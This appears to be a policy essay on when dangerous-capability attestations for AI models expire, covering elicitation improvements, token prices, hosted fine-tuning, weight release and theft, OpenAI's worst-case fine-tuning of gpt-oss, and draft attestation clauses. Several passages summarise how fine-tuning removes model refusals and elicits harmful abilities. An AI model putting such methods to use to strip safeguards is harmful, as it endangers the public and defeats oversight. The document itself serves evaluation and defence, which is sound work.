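Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate for o3 by 17 percent, and the new tasks then raised it by 55 percent. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria on the old tasks, and took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The software effect may be specific to the old tasks, because on the new ones the estimate for o3 was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

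An attestation for o3 with a threshold of 100 minutes would have been in doubt after this revision, even though nobody had found a way to get better performance from o3. The right response would have been to restate the threshold for the new tasks. But restating it after the Project Zero result would have been an evasion, because the model had done much better on the same benchmark.

Re-tests also depend on old models remaining available. METR had published estimates for 33 models but re-estimated fewer than half of them, partly because some were no longer public. When a developer withdraws a model, evaluators lose a chance to learn how much ability their earlier tests missed.

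### Who answers for a missed ability?

Suppose an evaluator attests that the laboratory model scores 52 percent, and a year later someone gets 65 percent from the same weights. The evaluator can say that the score is still accurate for its date, and that nobody can test with methods that do not exist yet. A relying party can reply that by writing "below threshold", the evaluator promised an upper limit on the model's capability.

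Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators should not make that promise, because a test gives only a lower bound on ability. They see no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. A model that has most of the component skills for a dangerous task might also learn the missing ones from material in its prompt, and failing a test of the whole task, or even of each part, would not rule this out.

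When the danger is human misuse, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations in 2024 still fell short, and that testers might outdo amateurs but not the best-resourced states. Outdoing attackers is not enough when a model acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human has found.

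This concession seems to me the only workable basis for a below-threshold attestation, and it also helps to divide the responsibility.

 

OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". If a capable user could have got 65 percent in March with methods already known, the evaluator made a mistake and should correct the record, since people may have acted on the result. If the method only appeared in October, the evaluator made no mistake, but relying parties still have to stop using the attestation. GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent result was a mistake, because debuggers were not new in 2024.

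The wording of the attestation decides what a later discovery can overturn. Suppose the evaluator allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, and someone later gets 65 percent:

| Wording signed on March 3 | With a known method and the same budget | With a known method and ten times the budget | With a new method and the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scored 52 percent in this configuration" | Still true | Still true | Still true |
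| "Can score at least 52 percent" | Still true | Still true | Still true |
| "Scores below 60 percent with up to 10 million tokens and methods known today" | Wrong from the start | Still true | Still true, but no longer enough to rely on |
| "Cannot score 60 percent" | Wrong from the start | Wrong from the start | Wrong from the start |

The first two wordings are safe for the evaluator because they set no ceiling, but for the same reason they give a relying party no grounds to believe that the model is below 60 percent. AISI and OpenAI both recommend describing a result as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. That is honest, but an attestation that reports only a lower bound does not include the claim that the model is below the threshold. The third wording keeps a ceiling and limits it to conditions that the evaluator could investigate.

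An evaluator can make the limited claim more useful by reporting how fast the score was rising at the end. If the last doubling of the budget added s points, and the same pace continues, the budget needed to reach the threshold T from a score S is:

> required budget = tested budget × 2^((T − S)/s)

If the laboratory model went from 49 to 52 percent with the last doubling, its eight-point margin would last for 2.7 more doublings, or about 6.3 times the tested budget, which many attackers could afford. If it went from 51.5 to 52, the margin would last for 16 doublings, or more than 65,000 times the budget. The score and margin are the same in both cases. The formula can't account for a new method that makes the curve steeper, so the second result is reassuring about larger budgets but gives little evidence about new methods.

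### When tokens get cheaper

Attackers have limited money, which buys more tokens as the price per token falls. AISI points out that abilities that were once prohibitively expensive may then become affordable. This requires no new method and no change to the model.

With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The group in the laboratory example has about $15,000, enough for 1,500 attempts at the average price. If the price halved, the group could pay for 3,000 attempts, or for 1,500 with twice as many tokens each.

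On the steeper of the two curves above, each halving of the price would add three points for a user with a fixed dollar budget. If prices halved every six months, the eight-point margin would be gone in 16 months. The real rate will differ between models. A developer may keep the price of an old hosted model fixed while selling newer ones for less, in which case the old model's margin doesn't shrink. After a weight release, anyone with cheaper hardware can run the model at a lower cost.

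Cheaper attempts also make unreliable models more useful to an attacker. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time costs $200 per success, or $100 if the price of an attempt halves. This calculation works when the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has succeeded, as in breaking into a computer. Someone following a model's laboratory advice might need weeks and fresh materials to find out, so tokens would be a minor part of the cost.

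An attestation should therefore state its budget in tokens and give the price on the day of the test. Otherwise, a claim about what $10 can buy would change meaning whenever the developer changed its prices.

### Measuring how fast elicitation improves

Nobody has a good estimate of how much a year of better methods typically improves a model whose weights haven't changed. The Project Zero result is a large gain on one benchmark, and Time Horizon 1.1 changed the tasks as well as the software. Most other comparisons vary the scaffold or budget at a single point in time.

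A cleaner experiment would keep the model, tasks and scoring the same. Developers would preserve the exact version that evaluators had attested. A year later, the evaluators would run it with the old scaffold and with the current best one, each at the old token budget and at a larger one. Suppose the laboratory model again scored 52 percent with the old scaffold and old budget, 54 with only the larger budget, 61 with only the new scaffold, and 64 with both. Better scaffolds would then be the main threat to the claim, and limiting tokens would do little to protect it. If the larger budget alone had raised the score to 61, the evaluators could keep the claim for users who stay below that budget.

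The evaluators would have to test several models and dangerous skills, repeating each condition often enough to separate a real gain from luck. A typical gain of one or two points a year would support the material-change view for frozen models with comfortable margins. Frequent gains of ten points or more would mean even an unchanged model needs a new test every year.

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. An evaluator could then tell when a test has allowed enough computation for the methods it used. But evaluators can estimate the effect of methods that don't exist yet only from the record of how old models have done with new methods. They can start that record with any model whose developer agrees to keep a copy.

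## What fine-tuning access and weight release change

A user's scaffold, however good, uses the weights that the evaluators tested. Fine-tuning access and weight release let other people change those weights, creating versions of the attested model that nobody has tested.

To cover the family, the below-threshold claim needs one more term. Let R stand for the data, computation and skill that someone can put into further training, and let F(M, R) be the set of all models they could make from M with those resources. The claim becomes:

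> S(M′, C, E, B) < T for every model M′ in F(M, R)

Evaluators can make and test only a few members of this set, so their best score is again a lower bound. The size of the set depends mostly on who controls R. A company that hosts fine-tuning decides which customers and data to accept and how much training to sell. After a weight release, R is whatever the best-equipped person with a copy can supply.

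### Hosted fine-tuning

A law firm might pay a developer to fine-tune a private version of a hosted model on the firm's old documents so that the model writes drafts in the firm's house style. OpenAI's framework lists this kind of access together with weight release, but the two create very different situations for an evaluator.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider can inspect it | Anything, unseen |
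| Filters on requests and answers | The provider can keep them running | Users can switch them off |
| Modified versions | The provider can test each one before use | Nobody knows how many exist |
| After a mistake | The provider can withdraw a version or close the service | Nobody can recall the copies |

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says hosted fine-tuning gives more scope for misuse than ordinary access but carries less risk than weight release. The company sells a fine-tuning service and publishes the weights of its own models, so it has an interest in both, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

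The best-known problem with fine-tuning services is that they can weaken a chat model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that this could happen even when the customer's data was harmless and nobody intended it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded in a policy brief on this research that closed models with a fine-tuning service are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". That was fair for refusals, but it understates the provider's ability to withdraw a bad version the next day.

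Providers have since added moderation. In 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning* reported that this moderation blocked some earlier attacks, but that deliberate fine-tuning could still produce versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that complied fully with dangerous requests. An attestation about a hosted model's safeguards is therefore weak evidence about customers' fine-tuned versions unless the evaluators also tested the fine-tuning service.

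A provider can check a fine-tuned model for harmful training before the customer can use it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that examined the training data and the model before and after training, then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score. In tests on eight strong attacks, the agent could detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment.

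Because abuse is rare, most of the customers flagged by even a good detector will be honest. Suppose 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month are harmful, and the detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Staff would get about 105 alarms, five of them real. They could review that many, but the five harmful model versions the detector missed would still go into use.

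### Lost refusals and new abilities

Fine-tuning can invalidate an attestation by weakening the model's refusals or by increasing its capabilities, and these changes need different tests. If a customer trains the laboratory model on legal drafts, for example, its refusals may weaken while its troubleshooting score, measured with refusals switched off, stays at 52 percent. A claim about safeguards would then fail for that version, but the claim that the model scores below 60 percent would still hold.

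A biotechnology company might instead train the model on its own laboratory protocols and raise the score to 61 without weakening any of the model's refusals. The ability claim would then be false, though the safeguard claim would still hold. A screen for malicious training data would probably approve the fine-tuning job, because the company meant no harm. To catch this, the provider has to repeat the capability test on the customer's version, which is practical if the test is automated and the evaluator lets the provider run it.

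After weights are released, someone will almost certainly remove the model's refusals, so the debate about released weights is mostly about the second kind of failure, where someone adds ability to the model, and how much they can add.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate their worst-case risks. It trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as the company could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

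The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software, specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they added training with a web browser and specialist data, including practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges. They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, and of open models they had not retrained.

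| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of the three others |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
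| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both 0 percent without hints | Not compared |

A model's refusal can easily be mistaken for inability. On the long-answer test, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. Much of the improvement therefore came from the tool or from ability the model already had. Even with targeted training, the model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

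In cybersecurity, retraining raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly due to managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on the general skills involved. Retrying helped, but the team estimated that reaching 75 percent on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

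According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the retrained version of gpt-oss did not reach OpenAI's High capability threshold for either biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open models, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

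Only gpt-oss received the extra training, so the comparison with other open models made it look relatively more dangerous. Where another model matched it anyway, that model was probably the more dangerous of the two. The comparison with the threshold is less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, that their scaffolds were simple, and that restoring the filtered documents through further initial training might have produced larger gains. Each of these limitations would make the true worst case higher than the one they measured.

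### What METR asked OpenAI to change

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and published its account that October. It worked from an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which the closed model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a pass there might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI replaced an earlier version of the test, which had overstated performance, with a corrected one and reran every model. It also added training data closer to the test, reported how extra computation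 affected scores, described the attacker it assumed and separated out the effect of refusals.

The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. OpenAI carried out only two of METR's six requests for additional tests.

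The missing threshold is the most serious of these gaps for an attestation. OpenAI's finding has the form S < T, with T withheld. Relying parties could accept a secret threshold if an independent evaluator had seen and vouched for it, but METR had not seen it. METR also described o3 as close to the High threshold, so a retrained model that matched o3 on SecureBio's tests may have been only slightly below it, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out by how much.

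METR was working under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### What open-weight developers did in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab followed OpenAI's example most closely. Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, it ran an in-house fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the lab also tested variants with suppressed refusals. Four outside organizations had early access, and one, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber abilities.

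The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This doesn't establish that Inkling is below a given risk threshold, because the conclusion could be true even if Inkling and the existing models were all above it.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a programming model with 32 billion parameters to three other open models and found it similar or weaker. The tests left out malicious fine-tuning because Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta plans to include such fine-tuning in future evaluations.

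I don't think that assumption works for released weights. One expert can retrain the model and publish the result for users with no expertise to download. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Meta also had a reason to go further, based on its own tests. On some hacking challenges, a model offered only general advice when it could have used its tools, and Meta suspected that safety training was the cause. Retraining the model would have been one way to check.

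OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a million dollars, while Meta assumed one who couldn't fine-tune a model at all. Attestations based on these different assumptions could have the same wording, "below threshold". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should describe potential attackers more systematically and in more detail. An open-weight attestation has little meaning without that description, because the description largely determines R.

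Government institutes tested leading Chinese open models but published the results after the models' release. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. AISI published its tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 8, 2026, about a month after the weights came out. Defenders can still use results that arrive this late as a warning, but developers can't use them to decide whether to release the weights.

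No outside body is publicly known to have carried out worst-case training itself before a release in 2026. The nearest precedent is still gpt-oss, for which OpenAI made a worst-case model and SecureBio helped test it. If the developer does the training, relying parties have to trust that it tried hard to produce a result that could block its own launch.

### Can an attestation survive release?

The strict view that release voids every earlier attestation is right about safeguards on downloaded copies, though a safeguard attestation can remain valid for the hosted service.

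Whether an attestation about abilities remains valid after the weights are released depends on what the evaluators tested. If they tested only the original weights, the attestation covers only people who leave those weights unchanged, while a relying party is worried about people who modify them. If the evaluators instead spent two million dollars trying to raise the laboratory model's score and got it from 52 to 57 percent, they would have evidence about the family of modified models. That evidence should still count after release, because release is the event they were preparing for.

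Such a test is most reliable when the testers have better tools than any likely attacker. In August 2025 OpenAI could plausibly claim that advantage in reinforcement learning. Its disappointing results in cybersecurity also suggest that a modest amount of further training may add little to a model that has already been trained extensively.

That advantage shrinks with time. Xiaomi's training run on its smaller model cost $0.9 million, roughly the low end of the budget range OpenAI assumed, and added 17 points on a programming test. Xiaomi's model was still in development, so the same spending might improve gpt-oss less. Even so, anyone relying on the 2025 result in late 2026 has to assume that better training methods would not have changed it.

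People can also use stronger models to retrain older ones. Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that open models can gain harmful capabilities when fine-tuned on the answers of better-protected frontier models. F(M, R) can therefore grow even if M never changes.

Releasing weights also lets people build on one another's modified versions. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own use and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could start from that version and benefit from the start-up's data, staff and computing budget. OpenAI's threat model did not include this, so it was outside the scope of METR's review. Customers using hosted fine-tuning normally can't build on one another's versions unless the provider lets them.

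If better retraining added two points a year to the laboratory model's worst case of 57 percent, its three-point margin would last 18 months. The developer of a hosted model could then test it again or retire it. If the weights had been released, relying parties would know from the end date to stop believing the claim, but the model would remain in circulation. The margin therefore has to last as long as anyone is likely to choose that model.

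Attackers may not use an open model for long, because newer ones soon replace it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reported a similar gap using a newer model, GLM-5.3. An attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to spend a million dollars on gpt-oss when much stronger weights are free. An expired claim about an old model is still invalid, but it does less harm once stronger open models are available.

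An attestation that a release adds little to what is already available tends to stay valid, because later releases make the older model matter less. But a series of releases that each meet this standard can together pass a threshold. If the best open model scores 52 percent on the laboratory test and each new release beats the last by two points, the fourth reaches 60, though each developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

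The baseline can also move quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's flagship model in July. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. By December, Kimi K3's successor had matched a leading closed model from June on three of AISI's new cyber ranges. The tests differed, so the results don't give a rate of progress, but a developer who used July's open models as a baseline would have needed a new one within months.

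A period of hosted fine-tuning before release could improve the worst-case test. It would give evaluators hundreds of real customer versions to examine, including some with abilities nobody intended, while the provider could still close the service. Thinking Machines Lab recommends such stages and says they need not end in release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also looks for policies between fully open and fully closed. Malicious users would probably behave better while the provider was watching, so the customers' versions could supplement deliberate worst-case training but not replace it.

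### Does filtering leave less to recover?

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering that subject out of the training data. An attacker who removes the model's refusals should then get less help with the subject. Thinking Machines Lab cites early evidence for this approach, including *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, which reports that filtering makes open models harder to tamper with. The lab still considers the question unsettled, because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed.

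OpenAI's results on data filtering were discouraging. It had filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's initial training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After both models were given the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, so stricter filtering might still work. The researchers also saw some reason for hope, because if removing biology data made so little difference, restoring it might not give an attacker a quick gain.

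Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. This means it failed twice as often as that version, though it still scored higher than its predecessor.

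Kimi K3.1 Pro was also still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges, which no open-weight model had done before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot had said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it arguably kept its word, since closed models were already at that level. But the release did advance the frontier for open models, which is the relevant one for anyone concerned with what attackers can download and modify.

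Hacking may be especially hard to filter out of training data, because it draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for. Growing a pathogen depends more on specialized facts, so filtering could work better there. In either field, a filter should not count towards an attestation until someone has tried to train the missing material back in. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers will probably still need to develop methods that stop users from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks, among other approaches.

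### Stolen weights

A developer can lose control of a model without deciding to release it. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but by early March copies were circulating on public file-sharing networks.

Stolen weights have the same hash as the attested model, so they would pass the strict rule's simplest check. But the thief runs them without the developer's filters or monitoring and can train them on anything. A safeguard attestation would remain valid for a hospital that uses the hosted service but would be void for the stolen copy. A government could no longer rely on a claim about what the model lets anyone do, unless the evaluators had also tested a worst case.

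That worst case might have to be more severe than the one for a planned release. Someone able to steal closely guarded weights may well have more money and skill than the attacker OpenAI assumed. The thief could also take a stronger internal model, or the version without refusals that the developer prepared for its evaluators, and the attestation may cover neither. If the thief keeps the copy private, relying parties have no event to react to, and the developer may not know about the theft. An evaluator who signs an attestation for a hosted model should therefore say whether the claim assumes that the weights stay secret.

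### Retraining models that are already public

Evaluators can measure how long a worst-case test result stays valid by repeating the test. They can do this with gpt-oss without a developer's permission because its weights are public, and those weights will stay the same. An independent team could train one version of the model with methods like those OpenAI used in 2025, and another, on the same budget, with the best current methods and help from current models. It could then give both versions the original tests. The team would work in a secure facility and publish only the scores.

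If the second version scored within a point or two of the first, that would be good evidence that a careful worst-case test can hold for more than a year. If it scored far above o3, nobody should still have been relying on the August 2025 test by December 2026. The team would need OpenAI's threshold for High capability to say whether the model had reached it. They would also have to repeat the exercise on several models, because gpt-oss had unusually thorough training before release and may have had less room to improve than most.

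Moonshot could help settle the dispute about filtering, because it has a similar version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the risk-reduction measures. Evaluators could train both versions on the same cyber material, a little at a time, and track the 9.5-point gap. If the gap closed after a few hours of training, filtering would have added little to an attacker's costs. If it remained after a million dollars' worth of training, an evaluator could reasonably count it towards the safety margin.

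## How an attestation can state its own expiry conditions

An evaluator can state in an attestation how later changes would affect it, such as a developer opening a fine-tuning service or a researcher publishing a better scaffold, just as a loan agreement sets out what counts as a default. This saves relying parties much of the work of judging the effects themselves. No published evaluation appears to contain a full set of such clauses, but METR's evaluations contain several.

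### What METR's reports already contain

METR's Frontier Risk Report gives an assessment window, which shows the period it covers. The outlook for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is limited to six months and assumes the trend does not break. A footnote in METR's updated review of Anthropic's February risk report limits the review to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

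METR (2026) also set a precedent for corrections in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. It tied the review to two dated versions of the report, from February 11 and March 3, and promised an update if the public version included changes that materially affected its opinions. It published both versions of its review with an appendix on the differences.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed five assumptions beside the statements from OpenAI that supported them. In one statement, OpenAI said it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work inside the company. If OpenAI had started doing so in January, that statement would no longer have supported the assessment.

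None of these reports appears to include a duty to give notice, an event that suspends the finding or a way to settle disputes. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Readers may also miss newer findings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now lists a second round of company assessments, from August to October 2026, but the first report had no end date to prompt readers to look for the second round.

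### The dates

Suppose an evaluator tests a hosted model called Alder on 400 questions about a dangerous skill, sealed so that outsiders never see them. With the best elicitation method, Alder answers 41 percent correctly. Allowing for sampling error, the evaluator is 95 percent confident that Alder scores at most 45 percent with that method. The threshold is 70 percent, which leaves a margin of 25 points.

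Scores on similar tests have been rising by 2.5 points a month as developers update their models, and the evaluator wants to keep 10 points in reserve for methods it may have missed. The formula for a validity period, adapted to a percentage score, gives:

> (25 − 10) / 2.5 = 6 months

The public text contains none of these numbers except the six months. The rest are in a sealed annex. The first clause reads:

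> This attestation covers Alder, build 4.0, as we tested it up to March 1. It is valid through September 1. A re-test of a changed version can make the end date earlier, but only a complete new test can make it later.

The last sentence stops a developer from renewing the attestation indefinitely with a series of quick checks.

### Void, suspend and limit

> This attestation is immediately void for any newly trained model sold under the same name and for every copy of the weights outside the developer's control. It is void for all versions if we lose access to the model or if a developer statement in Schedule A proves false.

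This list should be short. After any event on it, the old test no longer supports any conclusions about the system, and people can tell that the event has happened without estimating a capability. Schedule A holds statements like those OpenAI gave METR, for example that the developer did not suppress the relevant skill in the tested version. An evaluator who has tested the worst case before a planned weight release can sign a separate attestation for the released weights.

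> We suspend this attestation for any version with changed weights, a new tool, added memory or a longer context window until we publish the outcome of a re-test. We also suspend it if a newly published method raises scores on any model by more than the amount in the annex. If we have not lifted a suspension within 40 business days, the attestation is void for that version.

Without the time limit, an understaffed evaluator could leave a version suspended for a year, and customers would come to treat suspension as a formality. A predetermined change control plan could exempt routine maintenance.

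Developers will often argue that an old result carries over to a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 drew on the company's assessment of Claude Fable 5, which had found very low alignment risk, and noted that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall". An evaluator should instead ask for a comparison on the attested skill, because a model that is weaker overall can still be better at that skill.

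> This attestation covers use through the developer's own service, with the tools in Schedule B and up to 10 million tokens per attempt. It does not cover versions that customers have fine-tuned.

A limit works only if relying parties can tell whether they are within it. A hospital might not know that its software vendor has fine-tuned Alder, so the developer should have to label fine-tuned versions.

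### Notice, disputes and withdrawal

> The developer will give us the final version at least 20 business days before a planned change. It will tell us within one business day of an unplanned change, or of learning that someone else may hold the weights. Each month it will confirm in writing that it has made no other changes and that its own results do not contradict ours. If a confirmation is five days late, we suspend this attestation for all versions.

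*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The clause calls for the final version because, according to the paper, a model can change significantly during the 20 days, and the evaluators may then have tested something different from what the developer releases.

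The monthly confirmation gives developers a reason to disclose updates. A developer that does not disclose one must either make a false statement in writing or miss the deadline and temporarily lose the attestation.

> The developer has three business days to correct factual errors before we publish a decision. If it disputes a suspension, the suspension stays in force while a second evaluator repeats the test. The higher score stands unless the second evaluator finds an error in it.

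*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct facts without letting them influence the conclusions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that replicating a test can also expose coding errors, biased scoring and sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, and that assessors usually reserve replication for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The second evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, so the first evaluator has to keep them.

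The two scores may well differ. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. If the attestation makes a claim about a maximum, it is reasonable to let the higher score stand.

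> We publish the status of each version, with the date of the last change, and keep earlier entries in place. We may announce at any time, without the developer's approval, that people should stop relying on this attestation.

Reuel and colleagues include a status field in their public record, where a developer can mark a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. The field is voluntary, and the page omits it if it is blank. An attestation with a missing status should instead be treated as suspended, as it would be after a failed status check. The register also needs one fixed identifier for each version, since Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed under different names, including "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

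### Matching the re-test to the change

Requiring a full test after every change would bring back the main problem with the strict rule. AISI described three tiers of testing in 2024, with worrying results at one tier leading to the next:

- Tier 1 is automated. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Tier 2 adds elicitation by hand, new attack strategies and some expert probing, and takes one to two weeks.
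- Tier 3 adds full expert probing and sometimes studies of people using the model. It can take several weeks.

The evaluator also needs suitable access. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, including a version without refusals, read its raw reasoning and switch off its filters. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, control over how the model samples its answers, and log probabilities. AL3 adds access to the model's internal activations, its gradients and a detailed account of its training data.

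Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for larger jumps or when the decision to deploy depends on the result. They don't match these levels to AISI's tiers, but a reasonable pairing would be:

| Change | First re-test | Access | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint (a newly saved version of the weights) | Tier 1 | AL1 | Tier 2 if the score rises by more than five points |
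| New tool or elicitation method | Tier 2 | AL1, with the tools users will have | Tier 3 if the margin falls below the reserve |
| Fine-tuning service | Tier 2 | AL2 | Tier 3 if the attestation is to cover customers' versions |
| Weight release | Tier 3 | AL2, or AL3 if the release depends on the result | A separate attestation |

Twenty business days is just enough time for a tier 1 test followed by a tier 2 test, if each takes two weeks. Most tier 3 work takes longer, so a developer planning to release weights should give notice earlier.

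Tier 1 is the weak point. AISI describes its accuracy as low and leaves open how well results at one tier can substitute for results at a higher tier. If tier 1 misses a capability gain, the evaluator won't go on to tier 2. The evaluator should therefore start at tier 2 when the margin is already small, even for a minor update.

Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. AL3 is more doubtful, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried that level of access on a closed model. If a developer refuses the access a re-test needs, the evaluator can leave the changed version out of the attestation.

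### Alder's six months

In April, Alder's developer gives proper notice and replaces the tested model with a new checkpoint trained to write better code. After a tier 1 test, the highest plausible score rises from 45 to 49. The margin is now 21 points and, shrinking by 2.5 points a month, will reach the 10-point reserve in 4.4 months. The attestation extends to the new checkpoint, but its end date moves forward to August 22.

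The developer adds a browsing tool on May 20 and doesn't tell the evaluator until that morning. The evaluator suspends the attestation for the version with browsing, but it stays in force for customers who keep browsing off. A tier 2 test finishes two weeks later with a score of 55, so the evaluator lifts the suspension, but the 15-point margin lasts only until August 3.

The developer remembers to give notice of the fine-tuning service. The evaluator uses AL2 access to fine-tune its own versions of the model, and the best one scores 63 with browsing. That leaves a margin of only seven points, so the attestation still excludes customers' versions when the service opens at the end of June.

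On July 6, an outside paper reports that a new elicitation method raised another model's score by 15 points on a similar test. Until someone tries the method on Alder, the evaluator adds the full 15 points to both scores. This gives 64 without browsing and 70 with it, so both versions are suspended. Testing the method on Alder then shows gains of only four and six points, because the evaluator's original scaffold already did some of what the new method does. The version without browsing returns to the register, but the version with browsing scores 61, one point into the reserve, and stays suspended. A tier 3 test might justify reinstating it, but could not finish before its attestation ends on August 3.

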